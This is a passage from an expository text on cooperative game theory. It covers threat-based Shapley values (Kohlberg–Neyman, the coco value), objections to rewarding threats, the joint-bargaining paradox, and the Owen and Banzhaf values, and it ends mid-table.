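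Chander and Tulkens observe that in their economy S generally does better when outsiders merge, so the gamma rule already includes a degree of pessimism. When a merger hurts those left out, the gamma rule is optimistic instead. In one of Montero's examples, three separate players get 3 each, a pair gets 7 while the third player gets nothing, and all three together get 8. A pessimistic player expects the other two to merge, so his worth is 0 under both pessimism and delta but 3 under gamma.

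The example is also unusual because the players get a total of 9 apart but only 8 together. This can't happen in a partition function that comes from merged games, because a player who replaces everybody can always copy what the separate players did. The example needs some loss from merging that the original strategic game doesn't include. Smaller mergers can still reduce their members' total payoff. A pair of firms in the market loses by merging, so neither the gamma game nor the delta game is superadditive, unlike the games that von Neumann and Morgenstern's method produces.

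Partition functions are harder to work with because the ordinary core and Shapley value can't be applied to them directly. Kalai wrote in 2007 that the literature on them was not highly developed.

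## The Shapley value of a strategic game

Shapley's formula needs one number for each coalition. One approach, which goes back to Nash and John Harsanyi, uses how far a coalition can get ahead of the outsiders instead of how much it can earn. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) turned this idea into a short formula and a set of axioms in *Cooperative strategic games*. They call the result the value of the game, which measures each player's position before play begins, assuming the players can sign binding agreements, pay each other and make threats.

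### Bargaining with threats

In 1953 Nash described two players who each announce what they will do if they fail to agree. If both carry out these threats, they get d₁ and d₂. If they agree, they earn s, the largest total in the game, and by the Nash bargaining solution player 1 receives

d₁ + (s − d₁ − d₂)/2 = s/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

Player 2 gets s/2 − (d₁ − d₂)/2. No threat changes s, so player 1 wants to make d₁ − d₂ as large as possible and player 2 wants it as small as possible. The choice of threats is therefore a zero-sum game. If its value is δ, player 1 gets (s + δ)/2 and player 2 gets (s − δ)/2.

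Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in a working paper also called *Cooperative Strategic Games*, illustrate this with a game that looks symmetrical:

| | Player 2 chooses left | Player 2 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses top | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Player 1 chooses bottom | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

The largest total is 3, and players 1 and 2 get 2 and 1 respectively. The most each can guarantee himself is 0, by randomising, which might suggest 1.5 each, but player 1 has the stronger threat. He gets 1 more than player 2 in the top row and 1 less in the bottom row, whichever column player 2 chooses, so he threatens to play top and δ is 1. The division is the same even if player 2 threatens to play right, which would leave them with −1 and −2. An agreement then adds 6 to their total, and each gains 3.

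A threat counts for less if it also hurts the player who makes it. Suppose that when player 1 plays top, the players get 1 and 5 if player 2 plays left, and 2 and 4 if he plays right. When player 1 plays bottom, both get 0. Without an agreement, player 1 plays top and player 2 plays left. But player 1's payoff minus player 2's is −4 or −2 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row, so player 1 threatens to play bottom, δ is 0, and the players get 3 each. In effect, player 2 gives player 1 2 units of payoff so that he doesn't play bottom. If player 1 would lose 1 when he plays bottom and player 2 plays left, δ falls to −1 and the players get 2.5 and 3.5.

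This change does not affect von Neumann and Morgenstern's worths, which are 1 for player 1, 0 for player 2 and 6 for the pair. The Shapley value therefore stays at 3.5 for player 1 and 2.5 for player 2. Player 1's worth is calculated as if he plays top to protect himself, and player 2's as if player 1 plays bottom to hurt player 2, although player 1 cannot do both.

### Threat power with more than two players

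Harsanyi extended Nash's solution to more players in 1963 by a rather complex procedure. The formula of Kohlberg and Neyman needs only merged players. For each coalition S, one merged player replaces its members and another replaces all the outsiders. They play a zero-sum game over the difference between their totals, and the value of this game is the threat power of S:

δ(S) = max over x, min over y, of [Σ uᵢ(x, y) for i in S − Σ uᵢ(x, y) for i outside S].

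Here x is a joint mixed strategy of S and y is one of the outsiders. The outsiders' threat power is −δ(S), because they play the same game from the other side. For the grand coalition, δ(N) is simply the largest total payoff. With n players, the value of player i is

γᵢ = (δᵢ,₁ + δᵢ,₂ + … + δᵢ,ₙ)/n,

where δᵢ,ₖ is the average threat power of the coalitions with k members that include i. The last term gives every player an equal share of δ(N), and the others adjust it. Equivalently, the players arrive in a random order, and each player's value is the average threat power of the group that he has just joined. Six players require the solution of 31 zero-sum games, one for each way of dividing them into two sides.

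One of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples adds a passive third player to a familiar coordination game. Players 1 and 2 each choose A or B. All three players get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. When player 1 faces the other two, the difference is −2 if both choose A, −1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. He does best by choosing A with probability 1/3, which guarantees him −2/3. The other threat powers follow in the same way:

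| Coalition | Threat power |
|---|---|
| {1} or {2} | −2/3 |
| {3} | −2 |
| {1, 2} | 2 |
| {1, 3} or {2, 3} | 2/3 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 6 |

Player 1's value is (−2/3 + (2 + 2/3)/2 + 6)/3 = 20/9, and player 2's is the same. Player 3's is (−2 + 2/3 + 6)/3 = 14/9, and the three values add up to 6. Without player 3, players 1 and 2 would get 2 each, so player 3 pays each of them 2/9. Kohlberg and Neyman interpret this as a payment for not using the actions that would hurt him. A player with no strategies, like player 3, can still affect the division because he has money to offer.

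The threat powers do not form a characteristic function, since the empty coalition has a threat power of −δ(N) instead of 0. Lim (2023), in *Hodge Allocation for Cooperative Rewards*, corrects this by setting v(S) = (δ(S) + δ(N))/2. The ordinary Shapley value of v is then the value of the strategic game. Here v(S) is what the merged player for S would get in Nash's two-player bargain with the merged outsiders.

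In the three-firm market, suppose a coalition makes a units and the outsiders make b. The difference between their profits is

(a − b)(12 − a − b) = a(12 − a) − b(12 − b).

Each side maximises its own part by making 6 units, whatever the other does. Every coalition except the grand coalition therefore has a threat power of 0. A single firm and a pair are each worth 18, half of the cartel's profit. Each firm's value is 12.

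If firm 2 has a unit cost of 2, it would earn 25 as a monopolist, while firm 1 or firm 3 would earn 36. Firm 2 alone now has a threat power of 25 − 36 = −11, firms 1 and 3 together have 11, and the other single firms and pairs still have 0. Firm 2's value is (−11 + 0 + 36)/3 = 8.33, and the other two get 13.83 each. Kohlberg and Neyman give a general rule for firms with constant unit costs. All the firms share equally what the least efficient one would earn as a monopolist. The others then share equally the extra profit that the next least efficient firm would earn as a monopolist, and so on. Here all three firms share 25, and firms 1 and 3 share the remaining 11. With von Neumann and Morgenstern's worths, each firm would get 12 whatever its costs, because those worths ignore what it costs a firm to flood the market.

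The formula also covers games in which players have private information, and the members of a merged coalition then pool what they know. In one example, the market will favour one of two technologies with equal probability, and neither firm 1 nor firm 2 knows which. Firm 1 earns 4 if both firms choose the favoured technology, and firm 2 always earns nothing. Together they can expect 2, but firm 2 can cut this to 1 by choosing at random, so their values are 1.5 and 0.5. If a research firm joins that knows which technology the market will favour but has no other role, the largest expected total doubles to 4, and the values are 2 for firm 1, 1 for firm 2 and 1 for the research firm. If a fourth firm has the same knowledge, the two informed firms get only 1/3 each, while firm 1 still gets 2 and firm 2 gets 4/3.

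### The axioms

Kohlberg and Neyman prove that their formula is the only one that satisfies five axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The values add up to the largest total payoff in the game. |
| Balanced threats | If every coalition, including the grand coalition, has a threat power of 0, every player's value is 0. |
| Symmetry | Two players have the same value if their payoffs are always equal and swapping their strategies never changes anyone's payoff. |
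| Null player | A player who always gets 0 and never affects anyone's payoff has a value of 0. |
| Additivity | If the players play two unrelated games at once and add up the payoffs, their values add up too. |

Four of the axioms adapt Shapley's requirements to strategic games, and the balanced threats axiom is new. The working paper used a stronger version of balanced threats, under which all players get the same amount if no coalition smaller than the grand coalition has positive threat power. The published proof uses only the weaker version and goes as follows.

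1. Two simple kinds of game can produce every possible list of threat powers. In the unanimity game on a group T, each member of T gets 1 if all of them consent, and otherwise nobody gets anything. If T has t members, a coalition that contains all of them has a threat power of t, a coalition that contains none has −t, and a coalition that contains only some has 0. In the opposite game, each member of T names one or more members of T, and a player loses 1 each time someone names him. Its threat powers are the same with the signs reversed.
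2. Two games with the same threat powers must give the players the same values. Step 1 provides a third game whose threat powers are exactly the opposite. If the players play it alongside either of the two games, all threat powers cancel, so everyone's value in the combination is 0. By additivity, a player's value in either game is minus his value in the third.
3. In the unanimity game, efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom give each member of T a value of 1 and everyone else 0. The opposite game must give each member −1, because the two games together have no threat power.
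4. Every game has the same threat powers as some combination of these simple games, in suitable sizes. The axioms fix the values in the combination and therefore in the original game.

For example, in the game with values of 2 and 1, the threat powers are 1 for player 1, −1 for player 2 and 3 for the two together. The unanimity game on player 1 alone has threat powers of 1, −1 and 1, and the unanimity game on both players has 0, 0 and 2. These add up to the threat powers of the original game. Player 1 gets 1 from each unanimity game, and player 2 gets 0 from the first and 1 from the second, so their values are 2 and 1.

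The first step relies on *Games of Threats* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2018), which studies lists that give each coalition a number, where a coalition's number is the negative of its outsiders' number. Kohlberg and Neyman proved that versions of Shapley's axioms also determine a unique value for such lists.

The axioms also imply that no player gets less than he can guarantee alone. Suppose player 1 can guarantee himself π. For any division of the other players into two groups, he can form a coalition with either group and play the strategy that guarantees him π. His payoff then adds at least π to the threat power of each coalition. When the two threat powers are added, whatever one group can gain over the other cancels out, so the sum is at least 2π. Every coalition that includes player 1 belongs to one such pair, so his value is at least π.

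### What a regulator can extract

Kohlberg and Neyman use the value to measure how much an official could gain from bribes. In the simplest case, one regulator must either approve the projects of all n firms or reject them all. Each project is worth 1 to its firm and nothing to the regulator. When n is large, the regulator's value is about a quarter of the total output.

Suppose the regulator's coalition contains a fraction x of the firms. Approval puts it ahead of the outsiders by (2x − 1)n, and rejection leaves both sides with nothing, so the merged player approves if x is above 1/2 and rejects otherwise. In a random order, all values of x are equally likely. The lead is zero when x is below 1/2 and averages n/2 when x is above 1/2, so the overall average is n/4.

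If two regulators must both approve, each gets 5/24 of the output, so together they get about 42%. When they are on opposite sides, whichever side is behind can block approval, so neither side has any threat power. But each regulator gains from the coalitions that contain both of them, and these tend to be large. As the number of regulators who must all approve grows, together they get nearly all of the output.

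If either regulator's approval is enough, the regulators get only 1/24 each, or 1/12 (8.3%, rounded to 8.5% in the paper) together, because a coalition with only one of them can no longer stop the projects.

The official's share also depends on the form of his authority. An official who can approve each project separately gets half of the total profit, because he has a separate two-player bargain with each firm. If he can approve only one of ten identical projects, he gets 10/11 of its profit, because he can always turn to another firm.

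A penalty for rejecting the projects weakens the regulator's threat. If the expected penalty is a fraction c of the lost output, his coalition rejects only if x is below (1 − c)/2, and his share falls from 1/4 to (1 − c)²/4. A penalty equal to a fifth of the lost output reduces his share from 25% to 16%, and a penalty equal to half reduces it to 6.25%. The percentage fall in his share is therefore larger than the penalty rate, at least when c is small. In a game with only three other players, where the regulator also earns 1 if he approves, a fixed penalty of c lowers his value from 1.5 to 1.5 − c/4, so at c = 2 he gets the same as everyone else.

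### The coco value

For two players, Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai developed the same solution under the name coco value, short for cooperative-competitive. Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, split any game into two parts. If the players' payoffs are X and Y, then

(X, Y) = ((X + Y)/2, (X + Y)/2) + ((X − Y)/2, (Y − X)/2).

In the first, cooperative part, the players always get the same payoff, so they maximise it. The second, competitive part is a zero-sum game, and its minmax value determines a payment from the weaker player to the stronger. In the game with values of 2 and 1, the cooperative part is worth 1.5 to each player and the competitive part moves 0.5 from player 2 to player 1.

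The main example has two hot-dog sellers who each choose between an airport and a beach. The airport has demand for 80 hot dogs. The beach has demand for 155 if the day is sunny, which has probability 0.1, and for 30 if it is cloudy. If both sellers choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Seller 1 knows the weather but earns only $0.20 per hot dog, while seller 2 earns $2 and knows only the probabilities.

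| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium without an agreement | 10.3 | 88 | 98.3 |
| Best joint plan, without payments | 7 | 175 | 182 |
| Coco value | 55 | 127 | 182 |

In the best joint plan, seller 1 reveals the weather and takes the worse location. He can threaten to go to the airport whatever the weather and take half of seller 2's customers, which would leave him with $8 and seller 2 with $80. An agreement adds $94 to their total, and they split this gain equally, so seller 1 gets $8 + $47 = $55. The threat adds only about $3 to his share, because an equal split of the gain over the equilibrium would give him about $52.

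Kalai and Kalai's axioms include two that Kohlberg and Neyman do not assume. Monotonicity in actions requires that a player never gain by losing an option, and payoff dominance requires that a player whose payoff is always higher than his opponent's have at least as high a value. Monotonicity still holds with more than two players, but payoff dominance does not. The regulator who earns 1 from approval and faces a penalty for rejection never earns more than the other three players, yet his value is higher than theirs as long as the penalty is below 2.

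### Threats that nobody would carry out

The value rewards a player for being able to hurt others, whether or not he would ever do it. Diffractor made this objection in the LessWrong post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. Suppose a player acquires a costless way to inflict a loss of $1,000 that his opponent cannot avoid. The difference in their payoffs rises by $1,000, so he can demand $500 for not using it. If everyone divided gains by this rule, people would have a reason to invent worse threats purely for use in negotiations.

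The three-firm market contains such threats. When firm 2's cost is 2 per unit, its value of 8.33 depends on a threat to make 5 units while the other two firms make 6 between them. If it carried out the threat, the price would be 1 and firm 2 would lose 5. Its best reply to 6 units is to make 2, which would earn it 4.

Diffractor blames the monotonicity axiom and illustrates this with the game of chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. A driver whose car has no steering wheel can expect the other to swerve. If he gets a steering wheel, the other can demand that he swerve some of the time, so the extra option of swerving makes him worse off.

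Kohlberg and Neyman derive monotonicity instead of assuming it, so anyone who rejects it must also reject one of their axioms, and the obvious candidate is balanced threats. Take the game in which player 2 pays 2 to stop player 1 from playing bottom, and subtract 3 from every payoff. The largest total and all the threat powers are now 0, so the axiom gives both players 0. Without an agreement, player 1 would get −2 and player 2 would get 2, and player 1 would get −3 if he played bottom. The axiom therefore already requires player 2 to pay for a threat that would hurt player 1 to carry out. Kohlberg and Neyman accept this. They agree that an equilibrium analysis would dismiss the threat as not credible, but argue that players who negotiate cannot ignore it.

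As an alternative, Diffractor suggests that the players' fallback strategies should form an equilibrium, so that each player's fallback is his best reply to the other's. The players would then split the gain from agreement equally, as before. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which a shared random device recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring his recommendation. In the example with bottom, the fallback payoffs are 1 and 5, agreement adds nothing, and player 2 pays nothing.

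A drawback of this approach is that a game may have several equilibria. The symmetrical-looking game has three Nash equilibria, which give the players 2 and 1, 1 and 2, or 0 each. Using these payoffs as fallbacks leads to divisions of 2 and 1, 1 and 2, or 1.5 each, respectively. With more than two players, the theorist must also choose whether to treat outsiders as separate (the gamma rule) or merged (the delta rule). The following table shows how much these choices matter in the three-firm market when firm 2 pays 2 per unit. In each case the firms receive the Shapley value of the resulting worths.

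| How a coalition and its outsiders behave | Firms 1 and 3, each | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders do the most harm they can | 12 | 12 |
| Both sides maximise the difference (Kohlberg and Neyman) | 13.83 | 8.33 |
| Equilibrium against merged outsiders | 14.44 | 7.11 |
| Equilibrium against separate outsiders | 14.63 | 6.74 |

Diffractor later proposed a solution that avoids the choice among equilibria. One of two players, chosen at random, commits to an action. This first player asks the second for the reply that maximises their total payoff, and pays him just enough to match what he could earn by his own best reply. The second player then offers to switch to the best joint plan, guarantees the first player the same payoff and keeps the rest. A player's value is his average payoff over the two orders. A weapon that lowers the opponent's payoff equally whatever he does has no effect, because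 it reduces the total and the opponent's best alternative by the same amount. A threat to punish only the replies that the threatener dislikes still benefits him, but his gain depends on what he wants from the opponent, not on how much harm he could do.

This protection has a drawback. Suppose a baker has a loaf that is worth 10 to a customer and nothing to himself. As one reader pointed out, a rule with this protection would give the baker next to nothing for the loaf, because he gains nothing by throwing it away. The coco value gives him 5. His refusal to sell has the same structure as the regulator's refusal to approve, so a rule that ignores the regulator's threat also ignores the baker's.

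Diffractor also found that the proposal does not work well with merged players. In a simplified version of the example, player 1 can spend 1 to earn 10 for each of players 2 and 3. If opposing merged players divide their gains by the new rule and the Shapley value then divides the total, player 1 gets −1/3, although he could get 0 by doing nothing. Player 2 alone is worth 10, but players 1 and 2 together are worth only 9, because their merged player spends player 1's money to earn player 2's 10. For games with more than two players, Diffractor therefore gave up the reduction to two merged players and let all players commit one after another in random order.

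Some readers defended the original solution. One argued that a player who chooses his whole plan in advance may do well to commit himself to a threat he would regret having to carry out, since the commitment improves his bargain if the other side believes it. Another attributed the dislike of such threats to empathy and morality. On this view, a player's payoffs already include any concern he has for the victim, and moral rules are the result of earlier bargains that nobody wants to reopen.

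These replies show that threats can be rational, but people still have an incentive to invent them. That incentive matters little when the value is used to estimate how large a bribe an official could demand, but much more when an arbitrator announces the value as the rule for future disputes, because people would then prepare for those disputes.

Another suggestion was to use whatever actually happens when talks fail as the fallback. Nobody observes the conflicts that people avoid, so this works only where agreements sometimes break down. Cartels do collapse occasionally, and their members' output afterwards would show whether they flood the market or return to their best replies.

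## How merging changes the members' Shapley shares

The Shapley value and Kohlberg and Neyman's value both start from a fixed list of players. If two players merge before everyone divides the total, the list has one fewer player. Merge invariance keeps the pair's worth the same, but the pair's share of the total can rise or fall.

In the all-or-nothing game, three players earn 1 if they all cooperate and nothing otherwise. In the any-two game, which is that of the three-party parliament, any two or more of the three players earn 1 together. Each player's Shapley value is 1/3 in both games, so players 1 and 2 have 2/3 between them. If they merge in the all-or-nothing game, the merged player and player 3 need each other, so the merged player's value is 1/2. If they merge in the any-two game, the merged player can earn 1 without player 3, so its value is 1.

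The orders of arrival explain the difference. This table shows who completes a coalition that earns 1, and therefore collects it:

| Order of arrival | All-or-nothing game | Any-two game |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Player 3 | Player 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | Player 3 | Player 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | Player 2 | Player 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | Player 1 | Player 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | Player 1 | Player 3 |

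Merged players arrive together, which excludes the last two orders, where player 3 comes between them. In the all-or-nothing game, the pair collected the 1 in both of those orders, and it collects in only two of the four that remain. In the any-two game, player 3 collected only in the two excluded orders, so player 3 now collects nothing.

In 1977 John Harsanyi pointed out that players who bargain as one unit can do worse than if they had bargained separately, which is known as the joint-bargaining paradox or Harsanyi paradox. Besner (2021) notes in *Disjointly productive players and the Shapley value* that it affects every rule that divides the whole total and treats identical players alike. In a game with a payoff only if all n players cooperate, any such rule gives each player 1/n of the total. If c of them merge, n − c + 1 players remain and the merged player gets 1/(n − c + 1). If nine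 of ten players merged, their combined share would fall from 90% to 50%.

Chae and Heidhues attributed the paradox in 2004 to merging players giving up several "rights to talk" for a single one. In the all-or-nothing game they also give up a veto. Suppose three plots of land are valuable only as a single site, and two of the owners form a company. The third owner can argue that he and the company each have one veto, so they should split the price equally. The company can reply that it is bringing two plots. The Shapley value splits the price equally, because the worths in the merged game don't reflect how many plots the company owns.

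### When a merger pays

Two players are complementary if they add more together than the sum of what each adds alone. Without player 3, the complementarity of players 1 and 2 is v(12) − v(1) − v(2). If player 3 is already present, it is v(123) − v(13) − v(23) + v(3). Working through the six orders shows that in any three-player game, a merger changes the pair's Shapley total by

(complementarity without player 3 − complementarity with player 3)/6.

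In the all-or-nothing game, the merging pair's combined share changes by (0 − 1)/6, a loss of 1/6. In the any-two game, it changes by (1 − (−1))/6, a gain of 1/3. The change is the same whichever two players merge, so in a three-player game either every pair gains by merging or none does.

Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, proves the general version. A merger raises the merging players' total share if the other players reduce the complementarity between them, and lowers it if the other players increase that complementarity. Segal splits a merger between players 1 and 2 into an exclusion contract, which lets player 1 keep player 2's resources away from others, and an inclusion contract, which lets player 1 use those resources. In the any-two game, either contract alone raises the pair's total from 2/3 to 5/6. In the all-or-nothing game, exclusion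 doesn't change the pair's total, since player 2 already can't earn anything without player 1. Inclusion lowers it by 1/6, because player 3 now needs only player 1's consent.

Whether a merger raises or lowers the members' total share can depend on whether they trust each other. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, discusses a three-person economy in which players 1 and 2 earn 1 each alone and 2.5 together. Player 3's presence reduces their complementarity from 0.5 to 0.125, so a merger raises their total from 2.44 to 2.5. If players 1 and 2 have private information and no reason to report it honestly, they can earn only 2 together. Their complementarity is then 0 without player 3 and still 0.125 with him, so a merger lowers their total from 2.27 to 2.25.

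Besner shows that merging a pair of players with no complementarity in any coalition changes nobody's Shapley value. In *On Merge Properties of the Shapley Value* (2000), Jean Derks and Stef Tijs allow several groups to merge at once. They give conditions under which no group loses and apply them to two kinds of game that arise in telecommunications.

Voting games illustrate both outcomes. *Collusion Properties of Values* (Haller, 1994) studies proxy agreements, in which one of two players acts for both and the other becomes irrelevant. For the Shapley value, this is equivalent to a merger. If n voters have one vote each, a proxy agreement between two of them raises their total from 2/n to 2/(n − 1), unless a single vote is enough to win or the rules require every vote.

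With unequal votes, merging can reduce the pair's combined share. Suppose two large parties have 2 votes each, two small ones have 1 each, and a law needs 5 of the 6 votes. Passing it requires both large parties and at least one small one. Each small party makes the difference only if it arrives third, after both large ones, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders. The small parties therefore get 1/12 each, leaving 5/6 for the large parties. If the large parties merge, the merged party makes the difference unless it arrives first of the three remaining parties, so their combined share falls to 2/3.

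Haller also considers association agreements, in which either member brings the resources of both. These can leave the members worse off than a merger would. In the all-or-nothing game, if players 1 and 2 make such an agreement, player 3 needs only one of them, and their total share falls to 1/3.

### Merging players in a strategic game

The same thing can happen when the numbers come from threats. In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, player 1 decides whether all three players get 1 or all get 0, and the others have no choices. Player 1's value is 8/6, and players 2 and 3 each have a value of 5/6.

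| Who merges | Their total value before | Their value after |
|---|---|---|
| Players 2 and 3 | 10/6 | 3/2 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 13/6 | 2 |

If players 2 and 3 merge, player 1 faces a single opponent. Approval puts him 1 behind and rejection leaves them level, so his threat power is 0, and he and the merged pair each get 3/2. If players 1 and 2 merge, approval puts them 1 ahead of player 3, and together they get (3 + 1)/2 = 2.

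Each merger lowers the pair's combined Shapley share by 1/6. Players 2 and 3 lose by merging because, when they are separate, player 1 sometimes arrives between them. He then has one of them on his side, so approval puts that side ahead and his veto is useless. Players 2 and 3 together get 2 of the 3 units in those orders, but average 1.5 in the others.

In the three-firm market, the cartel earns 36 and each firm's share is 12, so firms 1 and 2 together get 24. If they merge before negotiating the cartel, their second factory gives them no advantage over firm 3, so any rule that treats equals alike gives 18 to the merged firm and 18 to firm 3. Firms 1 and 2 lose 6 because of how the cartel's profit is divided, whereas their loss of 2 without a cartel came from firm 3 increasing its output.

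The merged pair's share also depends on whether the merger takes place in the strategic game or only in the list of worths. Under the gamma rule, a single firm is worth 9, a pair 16 and all three 36. Merging firms 1 and 2 in this list leaves firm 3 with a worth of 9, so the pair gets 16 + (36 − 25)/2 = 21.5. But firm 3 earns 9 only if firms 1 and 2 compete with each other. If they merge in the game, firm 3 earns 16 on its own, and the pair's share falls to 18. Threat powers avoid this problem because they always treat the outsiders as one player.

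### The Owen value

A merged player's share still has to be divided among the members. In 1977 Guillermo Owen proposed a value for games in which the players have already formed a coalition structure. It averages what each player adds on arrival, as the Shapley value does, but only over the orders in which the members of each coalition arrive one right after another. If there are M such orders, player i gets

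Owᵢ = (1/M) Σ [v(the players before i, together with i) − v(the players before i)],

where the sum runs over those M orders. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, use this form. Each coalition's total is exactly the Shapley value of its merged player.

If players 1 and 2 form a coalition, only the first four rows of the table of orders count toward the Owen value. In the all-or-nothing game, players 1 and 2 each receive the 1 in one of these rows and player 3 receives it in two, so their Owen values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. In the any-two game, their Owen values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

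A two-step procedure gives the same division. First the coalitions divide the total as if each were a single player. The members of each coalition then play a second game, in which a subgroup's worth is the share it would have got by bargaining with the other coalitions on its own. They divide their coalition's share according to the Shapley value of this game, so a member who would do better bargaining outside the coalition gets more.

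Suppose a seller has one item that is worth 1 to either of two buyers and nothing to himself. If the seller forms a coalition with buyer 1, they can earn 1 without buyer 2. On his own, the seller would face buyer 2 and get 1/2, while buyer 1 would get nothing. The seller therefore gets 1/2 plus half of the remaining 1/2, which is 3/4, and buyer 1 gets 1/4. If there were no buyer 2, they would split the 1 equally.

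In the three-firm cartel, the Owen value gives firms 1 and 2 9 each if they bargain as a pair, the same as they would earn without any cartel. Owen took the coalition structure as given, so the value was not meant to explain why this pair would form. Hart and Kurz later used it to explain why coalitions form, assuming that players form them to improve their bargaining position.

Vidal-Puga shows that the effect of merging depends on the bargaining procedure. The members of each coalition first agree on a proposal, and one coalition, drawn at random, then puts its proposal to a vote of the others. If they reject it, the proposing coalition may have to leave the talks. If every coalition is equally likely to be drawn, this procedure leads to the Owen value in a broad class of games. Vidal-Puga instead makes a coalition's chance proportional to its size, so that members keep their rights to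 talk. Players 1 and 2 then keep their 2/3 in the all-or-nothing game and still get 1 in the any-two game. In the economy with the untrusting partners, the merger is now profitable whether or not the partners have private information.

However, this also rewards a coalition for adding members who contribute nothing. Suppose players 1 and 2 earn 1 together and player 3 never adds anything. If player 3 joins player 2, their coalition is twice as large as player 1's and gets 2/3 instead of 1/2. Player 2 gets 7/12 and player 3 gets 1/12. Vidal-Puga accepts this and argues that a player who adds nothing to the total may still add bargaining power. I find that hard to accept as a general rule, since player 1 could recruit idle partners too.

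### Rules that resist merging and splitting

In 1988 Ehud Lehrer identified the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf had proposed for voting in 1965, as a rule under which merging two players never changes their total. The Banzhaf value averages over coalitions, whereas the Shapley value averages over orders. Each of the other players is independently present with probability 1/2, and a player gets the average of what he adds to whoever is present.

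To see why merging is neutral, fix the set K of other players who are present. Player 1 finds player 2 there half the time, so on average he adds

½[v(K, 1) − v(K)] + ½[v(K, 1, 2) − v(K, 2)].

Player 2's contribution is the same expression with 1 and 2 swapped. When the two contributions are added, v(K, 1) and v(K, 2) cancel, leaving v(K, 1, 2) − v(K), which is what a merged player adds. In the all-or-nothing game, each player's Banzhaf value is 1/4, and a merged pair gets 1/2. In the any-two game, each player's value is 1/2, and a merged pair gets 1.

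The drawback is that the values need not add up to the total. The three players' values add up to 3/4 in the all-or-nothing game and 3/2 in the any-two game, but the total is 1 in both. The immunity also holds only for mergers of two players. If all three players in the all-or-nothing game merge, they get 1 instead of 3/4, because merging players 1 and 2 first raises player 3's value from 1/4 to 1/2.

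Haller shows that proxy and association agreements also leave the Banzhaf total of two players unchanged. Casajus proves in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value* (2010) that the Banzhaf value is the only rule that is neutral to two-player mergers and gives a player who adds the same amount to every coalition exactly that amount. Earlier proofs also assumed that the rule treats identical players alike, but Casajus found that this follows from the other two conditions. He shows in *Collusion, quarrel, and the Banzhaf value* (2014) that any one of Haller's collusion conditions can replace neutrality to mergers.

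Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, call a rule merging-proof if no group ever gains by merging into one player, and splitting-proof if no player ever gains by splitting into several. They prove that no rule that divides exactly the total and treats identical players alike can be both, even for games with a nonempty core. The all-or-nothing game shows this. Such a rule must give each player 1/3 when there are three players and 1/2 when there are two, so one of the two players could split himself in two and get 2/3.

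Their other results depend on the class of games. Many concern convex games, in which a player adds at least as much to a large coalition as to any smaller coalition within it.

| Rule | Can merging pay? | Can splitting pay? | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the total | No | Yes | Games with a nonempty core |
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Convex games |
| Dutta–Ray solution | No | Yes | Convex games |
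| Smallest contributor first | Yes | No | Convex games in which everyone can earn something alone |

The Dutta–Ray solution is the most equal division in the core. Take a four-player game in which any one player earns 1, any two earn 3, any three earn 6 and all four earn 9. Before any merger, both the Shapley value and the Dutta–Ray solution give each player 2.25. If two players merge, the Shapley value gives the merged player 4.67, slightly more than their combined 4.5 before, but the Dutta–Ray solution gives it only 3.

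Knudsen and Østerdal constructed the last rule in the table themselves. Players arrive in order of how much the grand coalition would lose without them, smallest loss first, and each gets what he adds on arrival. If players are tied, the rule averages over their possible orders. Suppose three players earn 1 each alone, 2 in total as any pair and 6 in total all together. Each gets 2. If two merge, the grand coalition would lose 5 without the merged player and 4 without the other, so the merged player arrives last and gets 5, compared with the 4 the two got in total before. In a convex game players do better by arriving later, and merging moves them towards the end.

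Both of these rules always choose a division in the core. Outside convex games, a rule that does this can't also ensure that players never gain by merging. The two buyers compete for the seller's one item, so the only core division gives the seller everything. If the buyers merge, a rule that treats equals alike gives them 1/2 together, so they gain by merging.

Knudsen and Østerdal left open whether a splitting-proof rule with core divisions exists for all convex games. The all-or-nothing game is convex, so no such rule can treat identical players alike. Their own rule avoids this problem only because its domain excludes games in which some players earn nothing alone.

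### The Merge and Union Shapley values

A group can be valued as a merged player even when its members don't actually merge, for instance when an outside decision maker wants to know which two members of an organisation matter most. Flores, Molina and Tejada (2014), in *The Shapley Group Value*, define a group's value as the Shapley value of its merged player, even if the members don't know each other and only the decision maker coordinates them. They call a group profitable if this value exceeds the sum of its members' separate Shapley values.

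Kępczyński and Skibski (2026), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, call the merged player's value the Merge Shapley value and propose an alternative, the Union Shapley value. With n players in all, s in the group S and t in a coalition T, the formulas are

Merge(S) = Σ [t! (n − s − t)! / (n − s + 1)!] × [v(T ∪ S) − v(T)],

Union(S) = Σ [(t − 1)! (n − t)! / n!] × [v(T) − v(T without S)].

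The Merge sum runs over coalitions T that contain nobody from S, including the empty coalition. It adds all of S to T at once and uses the probabilities for a game with n − s + 1 players. The Union sum runs over all nonempty coalitions T. It keeps the original probabilities for n players and removes any members of S from T.

The difference is easier to see in terms of what Harsanyi called dividends. A coalition's dividend is the part of its worth that its smaller subgroups don't already account for. In the any-two game, each pair has a dividend of 1, and the three players together have a dividend of 1 − 3 = −2. The Shapley value divides every dividend equally among the members of the coalition that creates it. If q of the t members of a coalition belong to the group, the group's part of that dividend is as follows:

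| Way of valuing the group | Part of the dividend | Players 1 and 2, all-or-nothing game | Players 1 and 2, any-two game |
|---|---|---|---|
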